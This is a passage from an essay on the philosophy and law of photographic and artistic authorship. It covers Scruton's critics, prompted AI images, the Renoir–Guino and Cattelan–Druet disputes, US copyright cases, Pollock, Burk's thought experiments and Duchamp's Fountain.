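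If every photograph needs processing, Scruton cannot simply dismiss darkroom work as painting. Paloma Atencia-Linares used this point to attack his claim that photographs cannot show fictions. As Costello reports, she argues that a photographer can combine exposures into a scene that never happened, and that the picture is still strictly photographic as long as the photographer works only by controlling how light falls on sensitive material. Costello finds this limit arbitrary, because it lets a photographer darken part of a print by giving it more light but not by rubbing it with a cotton bud in the developer.

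Dominic Lopes drops the limit and counts an image as a photograph if it comes from a photographic event followed by any process for making images. He denies that independence from the maker's beliefs separates photographs from drawings, because drawings can have it too. Galileo, for example, copied the patches of light and dark that he saw through his telescope, and learned from his own drawings that the moon was pitted. On Lopes's definition, Gerhard Richter's *Betty*, a painting made from a photograph, is also a photograph. Costello questions how far this definition extends. He imagines Richter projecting a postcard of Cologne Cathedral onto a canvas, painting it, and then scraping and smearing the paint until the canvas is mostly grey. It is hard to see what would make this a photograph of the cathedral, but Lopes gives no clear rule for excluding it.

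The new theory also makes it harder to say who the author of a photograph is. When the American photographer Garry Winogrand died, he left about 6,600 rolls of film that he had never edited, including 2,500 undeveloped rolls. Other people developed, selected and printed them, and 164 of the 400 pictures in the catalogue of a later retrospective came from these rolls. Costello points out that if a photograph does not exist until someone processes it, many of these pictures came into existence after their supposed author had died. Most people would still attribute them to Winogrand. He had decided where to point the camera and when to press the button, though he never corrected these pictures or chose to keep them.

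Costello thinks that new theorists have paid too little attention to what happens before the exposure. He takes up the photographer Edward Weston's advice to imagine the finished print in full before exposing the film. Weston gave this advice because he thought the camera worked too fast for anyone to correct the picture along the way. On this view the difficulty is speed, and a slower camera would remove it. If the planning and the scene are part of photography, Scruton can no longer set staging aside as part of another art.

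Together these replies greatly weaken the idea of the ideal photograph, but they leave some doubts unanswered. *The Real Challenge to Photography (as Communicative Representational Art)* sets Scruton's argument aside and defends a narrower claim, that "authentic" photography cannot develop as fully as painting into an art that communicates thoughts by representing things. New theorists also have to explain why people trust photographs more than paintings. Lopes answers that newspapers, courts and laboratories have rules about altering photographs. For example, Brian Walski's camera did not prevent him from merging two pictures from the Iraq war, but the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed him for it in 2003.

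### Whether the argument applies to prompted images

Much of Scruton's causal premise fails for a picture made from a prompt. Someone who asks for three pears on a blue cloth can get a picture of them even though no such pears existed, and she can get a picture of Silenus without finding a tramp to photograph. Her picture is like a painting in this respect, and viewers who know how she made it have no reason to wonder how the pears really looked. Aeon's *An individual cannot be ‘captured’ in a photograph* makes a similar point about generated pictures of people, which lack the "tantalising ignorance" that a photograph of strangers can create.

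Generated pictures of real people are harder to classify. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, asked a version of Stable Diffusion for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and kept the first result, a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on his head. Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face did not influence the picture. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs in the training data would have been different, and the generated nose probably would have been too. By Walton's test of independence from belief, the picture belongs with photographs.

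Magnus does not think that we see Lincoln through it, however, because of Walton's condition about mistakes. When he asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon" instead, he got a man who looked little like Lincoln. A spelling mistake could not change a photograph in this way. Later models may handle the misspelling correctly, but their pictures still depend on the words that people attached to the training images. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

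Lincoln is also an unusual case, because every photograph of him records the same face. Catharine Abell notes that someone drawing a mountain may follow a formula for mountains, so the drawing does not depend on the mountain in front of them. An image model's picture of pears is more like a drawing made from such a formula than like a photograph of particular pears. Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, calls generated images "fundamentally abstract" and argues that they lack specificity.

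Scruton's point about detail carries over better to generated images. He wanted viewers to be able to ask "Why?" of every visible feature of a work, even if they could not always find the answer. A photograph's details usually have some explanation, such as a freckle that appears because the sitter had one. A pear in a generated image may lean left because of the random seed, without the user having thought about it. Scruton wrote as if any image unlike a painting must be like a mirror, but a prompted picture can fail his test for expression without being a record of anything.

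Selection does not obviously solve the problem. A user who chooses one picture out of hundreds and gives it a title may be expressing a thought, but Scruton could say that she has found something suitable and pointed to it, as Wollheim's photographer did with the tramp.

The new theorists' definitions of a photograph are little help to her, because they all require a recording of light. Chuk (2024), in *Ontologies of AI Photography*, still counts generated images as an emerging kind of computational photography, because their source materials include traces of real things. Kobau (2025), in *On what a photograph is*, disagrees and classes them as "prompt art". The artist Boris Eldagsen, in PetaPixel (2026), also keeps them apart from photography, because he thinks the process matters to what a medium is. Chuk could appeal to Lopes's permissive definition, but she would then face a worse version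 of Costello's grey canvas problem, because each picture draws on a vast number of photographs and hardly any of them are recognisable in it. In any case, calling the picture a photograph would not show that it expressed its maker's thought.

Two of Phillips's points still hold. The training pictures help cause the generated picture of pears without becoming its subject, just as the lamp post need not be the subject of her photograph. And since no picture exists when the user finishes typing, her intentions can also shape the later stages if she repaints a corner or revises the prompt.

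The reply about control also holds, but only for individual features. Someone who asks for motion blur and gets it has a claim to the blur, much like the photographer with the slow shutter, but she has a weaker claim to the position of a lamp post she never mentioned. Weston's method helps her less, because she can hardly picture the whole composition before the program makes it. She can instead look at a result and change what she dislikes. Magnus observes that people typically use these programs this way, and that the final image then depends partly on their beliefs and attitudes. That dependence makes the image less like a photograph and closer to what Scruton admired in painting.

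Young and Terrone (2025), in *Growing the image*, answer Scruton differently. They argue that the image generator Midjourney is not an agent, because it has no intentions, and not a tool, because it is unpredictable and gives users little fine control. They call it a new kind of artistic medium and compare using it to gardening. The comparison challenges Scruton's demand for control over detail, which is too strict even for painting if it rules out the ridges that bristles leave in the paint. A gardener chooses the plants, places them and cuts them back for years without deciding where each leaf will go, and the garden can still show what she cares about. This defence suits users who keep reworking a picture. If a gardener plants one bed and never comes back, visitors can learn something about her from the choice of plants, but not much from the shape of each bush.

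## Renoir, Cattelan and the assistants who made their sculptures

French judges have ruled on claims by two sculptors who wanted credit for work they were hired to make for other artists. They recognised Richard Guino as co-author of sculptures credited to Auguste Renoir, but dismissed a claim by Daniel Druet, who had made wax figures for the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan. Both men worked from another person's instructions, so anyone who compares a prompt with an order to an assistant needs to know how much of the sculptures the artists' instructions determined.

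### Guino and the sculptures credited to Renoir

By 1913 Renoir was in his seventies and used a wheelchair, and someone had to tie the brush to his hand before he could paint. Barbarà (2022), in *Ricard Guinó, bones mans i bons advocats*, recounts that Renoir's dealer, Ambroise Vollard, urged him to take up sculpture anyway, promising to find him the hands if he had the ideas. Vollard first asked the sculptor Aristide Maillol, who declined and suggested his assistant Guino, a very talented but little-known young Catalan. Guino worked with Renoir until 1918, and together they made about thirty sculptures.

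The Renoir and Guino families later disagreed about how the two men worked together. According to the Guinos, Renoir gave Guino a sketch and a few precise instructions, and Guino then modelled the piece alone in the basement or the garden while Renoir painted on the ground floor. The Renoirs said that Renoir followed the work from his wheelchair and pointed out corrections with a stick. In both accounts Renoir conceived the figures and Guino shaped them, but the accounts differ on who corrected them.

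Guino's son Michel, also a sculptor, sued the Renoir heirs in 1965. Judges in Paris ruled in 1971 that Guino was a co-author, and in 1973 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, upheld the ruling. The Paris judges had compared the sculptures and concluded that Renoir had accepted some of the poses and expressions without dictating them. They saw Guino's own creative talent in those features.

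This finding limits what an artist can claim by adopting unplanned results. A painter who keeps a streak left by a loose hair takes no credit from anyone else. Renoir also kept things he had not planned, but Guino had chosen them, so Renoir's approval did not make him their only author. Guino's modelling did not cancel Renoir's part in the work either.

Museums had to change their labels from Renoir to Renoir/Guino, and Guino's side became entitled to half of any future income. Guino had died eight months before the final ruling. Recognizing him as an author also affects how long the copyright lasts. In a later American case over eleven of the sculptures, the court said that any protection would end seventy years after the last author's death (Loeb & Loeb, 2008). Renoir died in 1919 and Guino in 1973, so adding Guino moves that date from 1989 to 2043.

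Barbarà thinks the Guinos' lawyers were shrewd. They asked the court to add Guino's name to Renoir's, which collectors already valued, rather than replace it, and they blamed Vollard, who had died in 1939, for hiding Guino's part. Among other assistants, the printmaker Marcel Salinas brought a similar claim against Picasso and lost, and Louis Morel, who took over from Guino for Renoir's last year, never made a claim.

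### Druet, Cattelan and the missing defendant

Druet spent decades making wax figures of celebrities for the Musée Grévin in Paris. Noce (2022) reports in *Paris court rejects wax sculptor’s claim he is the true creator* that his figure of Pope John Paul II impressed Cattelan's dealer, Emmanuel Perrotin. Cattelan asked Druet for another pope, which became *La Nona Ora* (1999), where the pope lies on the floor as if a meteorite had struck him. Druet made more figures for Cattelan until 2006, including the one for *Him* (2001), a kneeling boy who looks like a young Adolf Hitler. Noce counts eight disputed works, and The Art Newspaper France (2022) counts nine.

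It is still hard to establish how free Druet was. Sara's *Making vs. ideating*, a newsletter for artists, quotes him as saying that his instructions were vague and came either in a ten-line fax from Cattelan or from collaborators who spoke a few words of French. According to Art@Law, Perrotin's lawyers replied that the instructions had "mathematical precision". The judges agreed with the gallery that Druet had received precise indications of the works' appearance and measurements, sometimes down to the millimetre. That is a strong finding, though measurements can specify the length of a pope's arm without specifying how to model the pain in his face.

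The parties disagreed less about the staging. The gallery's lawyer said Cattelan had decided to lay the pope on the floor, cut his legs, pin him under a stone and shatter a glass canopy above him. Druet claimed no part in those decisions.

In July 2022 the Paris court rejected all of Druet's claims, including one for €6 million, and ordered him to pay €10,000 to the gallery and to the Monnaie de Paris, which had exhibited the works. Druet had sued the gallery, a publishing company and the Monnaie de Paris, but not Cattelan. The court held that Druet could not ask it to take away Cattelan's authorship without summoning him. A law journal's note on the ruling, *Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 8 juillet 2022* (2023), calls the court's reasons exclusively procedural, though many reports presented the decision as a ruling that the artist with the idea is the author.

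The lawyers also disagreed about what the court had decided. Finestre sull'Arte's *Cattelan-Druet case, Paris court agrees with Italian* quotes Perrotin's lawyer, Pierre-Olivier Sur, as saying that the judges had given conceptual art its first decision of principle. Druet's lawyer, Jean-Baptiste Bourgeois, said that they had only found the procedure invalid. Bourgeois's account was more accurate. The judges remarked that Cattelan alone had specified how to position and light the figures and what message the staging might convey, but nobody had disputed this.

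The court also noted that Druet claimed to be the sole author rather than a co-author. This meant denying Cattelan any share in the works, though Druet had no part in staging them. Guino's side had avoided this mistake by claiming only co-authorship.

Druet appealed and lost again in June 2024. The appeal judges confirmed that his claims were inadmissible, and Finestre sull'Arte's *Cattelan also wins case on appeal against sculptor who made his works* reports that they cited Article L. 113-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code. The article presumes that the author is the person under whose name a work appears, unless someone proves otherwise. Guino's side had overcome that presumption. Druet might have had a reasonable case for co-authorship of the wax figures if he had sued Cattelan and could show that the faxes were as vague as he said. Neither court decided who authored the figures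 themselves, which can have a different author from the installation that contains them.

*Copyright Authorship in the Context of the Conceptual Artist's Studio* concludes that American and French law seem to give more weight to creative ideas than to labour. This is right about labour, as the telephone-directory ruling in *Feist* shows. But Renoir, like Cattelan, had the ideas for his sculptures, and his heirs ended up with only half the rights.

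### From taking dictation to making decisions

Artquest points out that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, does not say who counts as the author of a work of visual art, so national judges have to decide. The leading American case also began with a sculpture. In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence, a Washington group that campaigned for homeless people, planned a Nativity scene in which a homeless family huddles on a steam grate. The group had already chosen the subject, title and setting when it hired a Baltimore sculptor, James Earl Reid, to make the three figures. After its leader, Mitch Snyder, took Reid to see people living on the streets, Reid sketched only reclining figures. When Reid proposed suitcases for the family's belongings, the group insisted on a shopping cart.

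American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees make in their jobs, and the group argued that it was the author under this rule. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that Reid was an independent contractor, with his own tools and his own studio in another city. The group's control over the details of the sculpture did not make him an employee. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The Court left open whether the group might be a joint author, and the parties settled before any court decided the question.

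An author can leave the handiwork to other people. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had compiled a map of Long Beach Island, New Jersey, from older maps and his own survey, then directed a printing firm's employee in detail as she assembled it. A federal appeals court overturned a ruling that he was not the author. It reasoned that a person remains the author when others merely transcribe his expression, by rote or mechanically, and noted that novelists do not run the printing presses.

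*Lindsay v. Titanic* (1999) went further. Alexander Lindsay planned a film of the wreck, drew storyboards, designed the underwater lighting and briefed the crew on camera angles, but other people dived and filmed. He watched the footage at the end of each day to check that he had the images he wanted. The judge let his claim go ahead, reasoning that someone with so much control can be the author if the film duplicates his conception of it. The judge was ruling on Lindsay's own version of events, which had not yet been tested at trial.

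In its dispute with Jason Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office cites two cases to show that describing what one wants does not make one an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a company's liaison told programmers what tasks a payroll program should perform and how it should sort the data, but she wrote no code and knew no programming language. The court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), the court held that a builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch for a house plan was not a joint author of the finished drawings. The second case is harder because a sketch, unlike a spoken request, already puts something on paper.

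English judges draw a similar distinction. In *Donoghue v Allied Newspapers* (1938), the jockey Steve Donoghue had told racing stories to a journalist, who wrote them up. The judge held that Donoghue was not even a joint author, because copyright belongs to the person who gives the ideas their form. If he had dictated the articles to a secretary, they would have been his. Later judges have given more weight to people who contribute without doing the writing. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute over the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*, the Court of Appeal said that asking who did the writing is never enough, since devising a plot can also be part of creating a work. Nicholas Martin had written the script, but Julia Kogan was eventually recognised as a joint author with a one-fifth share.

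A scribe puts down what another person has already settled, so a different competent scribe given the same instructions would produce much the same result. A contributor decides things that the instructions left open, and those decisions show in the work. The distinction depends little on skill, since laying out Andrien's map may have taken more skill than writing up an anecdote about a horse. The same worker can be a scribe for one feature and a contributor for another. Going by the judges' findings, Druet was probably a scribe for the size of a figure but may have been a contributor for its face.

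A substantial contribution doesn't always make someone a co-author. Jefri Aalmuhammed, an adviser on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*, rewrote parts of the script and helped to direct some actors. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted that his contributions were substantial but held that he was not a co-author, because he had no control over the whole film and nobody had shown an intention to share authorship with him. The judges quoted the phrase "inventive or master mind" from the old dispute over the photograph of the cricketers. Guino would have had difficulty claiming co-authorship under this rule, since the sculptures first appeared under Renoir's name alone.

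### Rubens's price list and LeWitt's instructions

Artists' workshops divided labour in this way long before courts considered the practice, and buyers paid attention to who had done what. In 1618 Peter Paul Rubens offered a group of paintings to Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador at The Hague, in exchange for antique sculptures. In his list, Rubens graded the pictures by how much of each he had painted. He described a *Daniel* among lions as entirely by his own hand. Frans Snyders had painted the eagle in the *Prometheus*. A pupil had painted an *Achilles*, which Rubens had retouched all over. Another pupil had begun a *Last Judgement* after a larger one by Rubens, who promised to retouch it so that it would pass for an original.

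Carleton wanted only originals. Rubens told him that the retouched pictures were hardly distinguishable from originals, but that he had priced them much lower. Rubens had supplied the idea and the composition in both cases, so the higher price of the originals must have been for the details he had painted himself. Those details are close to what a copyright judge looks for.

Noce mentions Auguste Rodin as an artist who never carved his own marbles and whose authorship nobody questions. Rodin is a weaker precedent for Cattelan than this suggests, because he modelled his figures first and the carvers transferred them to stone by taking measurements from the model, which left them fairly little to decide. Pere Casanovas, a Catalan craftsman who has built sculptures for Antoni Tàpies and Jaume Plensa, describes his job similarly. In an interview that Barbarà quotes, he says that the sculptors'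 instructions survive in their original models, while his trace disappears.

From the late 1960s, other people drew many of Sol LeWitt's wall drawings from short instructions, without a model. In 1967 he had written that in conceptual art the execution is "a perfunctory affair" and that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art". For one drawing in 1971, he specified lines that are not short and not straight, crossing and touching, drawn at random in four colours until they cover the wall.

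LeWitt regarded the people who drew his wall drawings as collaborators. In *Doing Wall Drawings* (1971), he wrote that each of them would understand the same plan differently and that the artist cannot foresee what they will contribute. He thought the drawing was still the artist's work as long as nobody violated the plan.

An American judge might well find this plan too general to make LeWitt the author of every line on a particular wall. Museums credit him anyway, with good reason, because he offers the plan itself for viewers to consider, and part of the drawing's interest is in seeing how much can come from so few words. Critics and museums can credit someone for an idea, even though copyright cannot protect it. A person who writes prompts could ask for the same kind of credit, but she would have to exhibit the prompt, because viewers can't admire a plan they haven't seen.

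### Philosophers on sharing the credit

Several philosophers have tried to say when people who make something together are co-authors. In *We Did It* (2010), Sondra Bacharach and Deborah Tollefsen distinguish co-authors from mere contributors by a joint commitment, an idea they take from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Co-authors jointly commit to making the work as a group, which gives each of them obligations to the others. Someone who sells a sculptor her clay contributes to the sculpture without making that commitment.

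It is debatable whether Renoir and Guino had an agreement to share credit. Barbarà describes a real communion of spirit between them, but a dealer arranged the job and the public heard only of Renoir. If the lack of an agreement would exclude Guino, the theory would let a famous artist keep all the credit by never agreeing to share it. The same objection applies to American judges who look for an intention to be co-authors.

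Christy Mag Uidhir's account depends less on what the parties agreed. In *Minimal Authorship (of Sorts)* (2011), he argues that a person is never simply the author of a work, but the author of it as a work of a certain sort, such as a poem or a comic. To be its author in that sense, the person must be responsible for what makes it a work of that sort. Many people can therefore produce a work together without all being its authors. This suits the Cattelan dispute better than Druet's all-or-nothing claim. Druet could be the author of the pope in *La Nona Ora* as a wax portrait, while Cattelan is the author of the whole as an installation.

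Darren Hudson Hick's *Authorship, Co-Authorship, and Multiple Authorship* (2014) connects authorship with the power to select and arrange a work's elements. On this view, Renoir's use of the stick, if his heirs described it accurately, is good evidence of his authorship, because it shows that he could have a shoulder changed. But power alone seems too weak a basis for authorship. A rich sitter may be able to send her portrait back until she likes it, but if she accepts the first version, she has not painted any of it.

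### Replacing the assistant with a model

Suppose a customer asks a painter for three pears on a blue cloth. The painter decides which pear leans and how the light falls, so she is the author and the customer is not. If the customer types the same words into an image model, he contributes the same thing as before, and it would be strange if he became an author because a machine made the picture. The model cannot be the author either, since copyright law requires a human one, so the picture has no author. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on this comparison between prompts and instructions to a commissioned artist.

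Defenders of prompting can reply that a model has no rival claim to authorship. Reid and Guino's family wanted recognition, and denying it to them would have been unfair. A model does not want credit, so crediting the customer deprives nobody. That answers one objection to treating the customer as the author, but it doesn't show that he is one. In *Feist*, the telephone company lost its claim to its listings even though nobody else stood to become their author.

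A more promising reply is that a model has no intentions. The customer is not the author of the painter's picture because the painter's choices come between his words and the canvas. If a model makes no choices, all the choices are the user's, as they are when someone paints with a brush. The philosophers' theories support this reply at least in part. A program without intentions cannot commit itself to a joint project in Bacharach and Tollefsen's sense, and Mag Uidhir's account requires authors to act intentionally, so it would not be a co-author under either theory.

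Photography gives this reply some support. If Sarony had arranged Oscar Wilde on the settee and then told a skilled draughtsman to draw exactly what he saw, the draughtsman would very probably have been an author of the drawing. Sarony used a camera instead, and the US Supreme Court treated him as the only author. So a person who gives instructions can sometimes gain authorship when a machine replaces a human being, and the argument about the pears reaches its conclusion too quickly.

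The comparison with an assistant can be repaired, however, and is most useful when applied to one feature at a time. If a human assistant would have had to make a decision about a feature, the instructions did not settle it. Sarony had already fixed the pose that his camera recorded, but the customer left open how the pears would lean. If we take the painter out of the example, her decision about the pear is gone, but the customer still hasn't made one.

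Users who correct the picture have a stronger claim to authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges that some models released since early 2025 let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A user who asks for the left hand to be lowered, sees the result and goes on to correct the whole figure this way is doing roughly what Renoir's heirs said he did with his stick. If she supplies a finished drawing and the model only cleans up the lines, its role is like that of the printer's employee who assembled Andrien's map.

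Many users fall somewhere in between and would like to compare themselves with Lindsay, who also gave instructions and checked the results each day. But Lindsay had storyboards, so a court could compare the film with a plan made before filming. Someone without a sketch or detailed description may find it hard to prove that the picture came to match her original idea, since the idea may have changed to fit the picture.

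## Accident and choice in mezzotints, Pollock's paintings and Duchamp's readymades

When a person's idea changes to fit the picture in front of her, she has accepted something she did not plan. American lawyers who argue over whether accepting it can make her the author usually cite a 1951 case in which a judge imagined an engraver startled by thunder.

### The engraver and the clap of thunder

Alfred Bell & Co., a British print dealer, had ordered eight mezzotint engravings of well-known paintings, including Gainsborough's *The Blue Boy*. The paintings were old enough that anyone could legally copy them. During the Second World War an American art dealer and a printing firm photographed Bell's engravings and sold colour lithographs of them. When Bell sued, they argued that a copy of an old painting could not have its own copyright.

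To reproduce a painting as a mezzotint, an engraver drags a toothed tool across a copper plate to roughen the whole surface. He traces the painting's outlines onto the plate from a photograph, then scrapes the picture out by hand, varying the depth to produce light and shade. He takes trial prints and alters the plate until he is satisfied. In *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (1947), the trial judge in the Southern District of New York found that no two engravers could produce identical versions of a painting this way. He compared three engravings of *The Blue Boy* and saw differences, above all in the boy's expression. He thought the engraver's contribution was modest but enough for copyright.

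Judge Jerome Frank agreed in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (1951), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. He wrote that an author need only contribute something more than trivial that is recognisably his own. He added that the copyrights would be valid even if the engravers had departed from the paintings by accident. Bad eyesight, defective muscles or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder" might produce a variation, and an engraver who hit upon one "may adopt it as his and copyright it". In a footnote, Frank retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam at a horse's mouth right until he threw his sponge at the picture in a rage and the splash produced the effect he wanted.

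Lawyers disagree about whether later judges have to follow this passage. They do not have to follow dictum, which is a remark that was not needed to decide the case. In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) describes the sentence about adoption as something the court "held". A year later, in its brief against Jason Allen, the Office called the passage dictum and cited a 1995 New York decision that had done the same.

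The first description is defensible. American judges often treat a second, independent reason for a result as binding, and "even if" could introduce such a reason. The trial judge had also written that the engravers tried to reproduce the paintings faithfully, while Frank cited evidence that the engravers had not meant to imitate them. If the trial judge was right, some of the differences between the three boys may have been unintended. But he attributed the differences to the engravers' judgement, and nobody had found that any engraver slipped. The passage is probably dictum. Even if it isn't, it binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and Allen sued in Colorado.

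### What an author may adopt

Frank's sentence, read broadly, means that a person may become the author of any unplanned result by accepting it. Allen relies on something like this reading. The U.S. Copyright Office defends a narrower one, in which the result must come from that person's own work on the object. It argues that a person's own expression is original to her whether she meant it or not, but that approving expression she did not create cannot make her its author.

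Frank's examples fit the narrow reading better. The person scraping the plate is the one with weak eyesight or a startled hand, and the painter threw the sponge himself. The best evidence for the broad reading is Frank's footnote comparing such accidents to scientific discoveries like the X-ray, since physicists find X-rays rather than make them. But the examples in that footnote concern inventions and discoveries, and Frank spent much of the opinion explaining why the rules for inventors differ from those for authors.

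The broad reading would also have odd results. Ginsburg and Budiardjo warn, in a passage that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, that if people could become authors by adopting works they had no part in forming, the law would identify the wrong author and give people rights in ideas. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, gave the Office the example of going into a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. Finding one would not make him its author. Renoir had a better claim to the poses that Guino devised than Gervais would have to the painting, since Renoir supplied the sketches, but the French judges still made him share the credit.

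Six years before the mezzotint case, Frank had been more cautious. In the Second Circuit's *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corporation* (1945), the owner of a copyright in a board game and its rules sued over a rival version. The game was Acy-Ducy, first copyrighted in 1928 (*Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corporation*, Southern District of New York, 1944). Its rules came with a drawing of a traditional backgammon board. The person who copied the board had made small mistakes in the shading, and Frank had to decide whether these made the drawing original.

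They did not, because an ordinary observer would never notice them. Frank thought that someone who made an error in copying and saw that it added distinctiveness might get a copyright, but that this would raise the question of whether originality requires intention, which he left open. A footnote suggests why he found the question difficult. A painter's colour-blindness may make him a master of black and white, and critics may praise distortions that come from a fault in his muscles. It would be hard to tell which parts of such a painter's work he intended.

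By 1951 Frank had evidently decided that intention was unnecessary. *Chamberlin* still sets two useful limits on adopting an accidental variation. The variation has to be large enough to matter, and the engraver has to notice it, because he can hardly adopt a slip he never sees. Frank's hypothetical copyist had perceived what his error added.

The same court added another limit in *L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder* (1976), which concerned a plastic copy of an old metal coin bank in the shape of Uncle Sam. The plastic bank differed from the metal one in several details, but the judges traced the differences to the material and refused protection. The bank had little else that could count as original. A painting with ridges left by the bristles is still protected, because it is original in so many other ways that nobody needs to consider the ridges separately.

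The narrow reading is better, but it doesn't settle much about generated pictures. A user can say that her picture resulted from her own activity, since she wrote the prompt and started the program. Answering her requires an account of which results belong to a person's activity and which merely follow from it.

### How much Pollock controlled

The American painter Jackson Pollock laid his canvases on the floor and dripped, poured and flung paint onto them. IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* compares his *Autumn Rhythm (Number 30)* with paint that someone accidentally knocked off a warehouse shelf. The two might look alike, but nobody would debate who authored the spill.

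When the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on generative AI, several people argued that Pollock is the author of his paintings even though he could not have predicted where each drop would land, so a program's unpredictability should not rule out authorship either. The Office replied that Pollock did far more than envision a painting. He chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of the texture and the place of each addition, and carried out these choices with the movements of his own body. The Office concluded that authorship depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the outcome is predictable.

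Predicting a result is different from controlling it. Someone who orders a plaster Venus from a catalogue knows exactly what will arrive but has determined nothing about it. Pollock could not foresee the edge of a splash, but he directed the paint with the swing of his arm. He also saw each layer before he added the next, so an accident in one layer could affect what he did in the next. In a 1950 interview he denied that his pictures were accidents and said that he had "a general notion" of how they would turn out.

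Control requires some ability to predict, because a person who had no idea what a movement would do could not use it to achieve anything. Pollock knew how thin black paint behaves when it leaves a stick. A person who has used one image model for months may similarly know what "overcast" or "seen from above" tends to produce. The Office would say that she does not control how the model carries out those words. This is true of most details, but gravity and the thickness of the paint determined many details for Pollock too. The difference between her and Pollock is one of degree, as the Office's own test implies. It is large when she types one line and accepts the result, but smaller if she works on the same picture in stages and responds to what she sees, as Pollock did.

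### Burk's thirty-six Pollocks

The law professor Dan Burk would require less control of an author than the Office does. In *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock* (Burk, 2020), he tells thirty-six short stories about a fictional Pollock and asks in each who authored the paint on the canvas. He borrows his method from the law of accidents. Countless things help cause any injury, including the victim's decision to get up that morning, and judges hold people responsible only for causes that are close and significant enough. Burk thinks judges choose authors in much the same way.

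He separates the cause of the paint being on the canvas from the cause of the expression. Pollock can be the first without being the second. To be the second, he needs a general intention to make a painting, but he does not have to intend the particular pattern that results. Some of the stories differ in only one respect:

| What happens | Is Pollock the author? | Burk's reason |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves a window open, and the wind knocks paint onto a canvas. | No | He was not trying to make anything. |
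| He leaves the window open on purpose, expecting the wind to do this. | Yes | He is using the wind as a tool. |
| He trips over a ladder and spills paint on a canvas. | No | He was crossing the room, not painting. |
| He sleepwalks, dreams that he is Errol Flynn and attacks a canvas with a loaded brush. | No | He did not know that he was painting. |
| He builds a machine that sprays paint at random and switches it on. | Yes | He designed the randomness into the process. |
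| His assistant chooses the paint and positions the machine and canvas, and Pollock only switches it on. | No | He is carrying out the assistant's plan. |

On Burk's view, then, accidents within a deliberate act of painting belong to the painter, as they did to the mezzotint engraver, but a picture that is entirely accidental has no author.

The two stories about the window make this view harder to defend. The wind might throw the same paint into the same pattern in both, so that the only difference is what Pollock hoped for. His hopes explain why the second canvas is his project, but they do not obviously make the pattern his expression. If he arranged the cans so that red would fall on the left, he has a fair claim to that placement but a much weaker one to the shape of a particular splash. A court applying the Office's test might well give him no copyright in that shape.

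Burk thinks generated pictures raise almost no new questions. If Pollock trained a program on his own paintings and used it to make another, Burk would call him the author of the result, even if it surprised him. When someone else trains a network on Pollock's paintings, any author must be among the people who designed, trained or used the network, and sometimes none of them will be closely enough connected to the result to count as its author. Burk simplifies this second case by having one computer scientist do all three.

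Most people who use image models did not build or train them. They fall somewhere between Pollock using his own random machine and Pollock switching on a machine his assistant has set up. A detailed prompt brings a user closer to the first case, because she has decided some of what the machine will do. But Burk also says that a friend who describes a scene that Pollock then paints contributes only an idea, unless the description is quite specific. His approach is more generous to users than the Office's because it doesn't count their surprise at the result against them, but it gives no copyright to someone who only presses the button.

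Burk uses another story to test adoption. Over the years, paint drips onto the floor of Pollock's studio. Pollock sells the building, and the new owner cuts out a piece of the floor and exhibits it as an original Pollock. Burk says that it is not a Pollock, because Pollock never meant the drips to express anything. The new owner is not the author either, because he did nothing to give the paint its form. Burk concludes that adoption works only when it is connected to the act of making.

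The case would be harder if Pollock had sawn out the boards himself and signed them. The drips came from his own activity, so the narrow reading of *Alfred Bell* seems to allow his claim to authorship. Burk's verdict on the ladder suggests otherwise, because Pollock was trying to paint a canvas and not a floor. Burk notes that claiming copyright in the boards might be Pollock's best way to stop the new owner from selling them, but he would then have to say he was the author of something he wanted to disown.

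### A urinal on its back

In 1917 a porcelain urinal arrived for the first exhibition of the Society of Independent Artists in New York. It lay on its back, signed "R. Mutt" and titled *Fountain*. The society had promised to show whatever its paying members sent in, but its directors kept *Fountain* out, and the French artist Marcel Duchamp resigned from the board. Duchamp was already using the word "readymade" for manufactured objects he presented as art. An unsigned editorial in *The Blind Man*, a magazine he helped to publish, defended Mr Mutt. It argued that it did not matter whether he had made the fountain with his own hands, because "He CHOSE it" and had created a new thought for the object.

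The urinal soon disappeared, and a photograph by Alfred Stieglitz became the main record of it. Some historians think that *Fountain* was the work of the artist Elsa von Freytag-Loringhoven, partly because Duchamp wrote to his sister that a female friend had sent it in under a man's name. Most museums still credit Duchamp. Both sides would credit whoever chose and submitted the urinal, rather than whoever designed it at the factory.

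The American philosophers Arthur Danto and George Dickie explained in different ways how something can become art without the artist shaping it. Danto began with Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* of 1964, plywood boxes that look very much like cartons of scouring pads. He argued that if an artwork and an ordinary object can look the same, what makes one of them art must be invisible. In "The Artworld" (1964), he said that viewers need some knowledge of art theory and art history to see such a thing as art.

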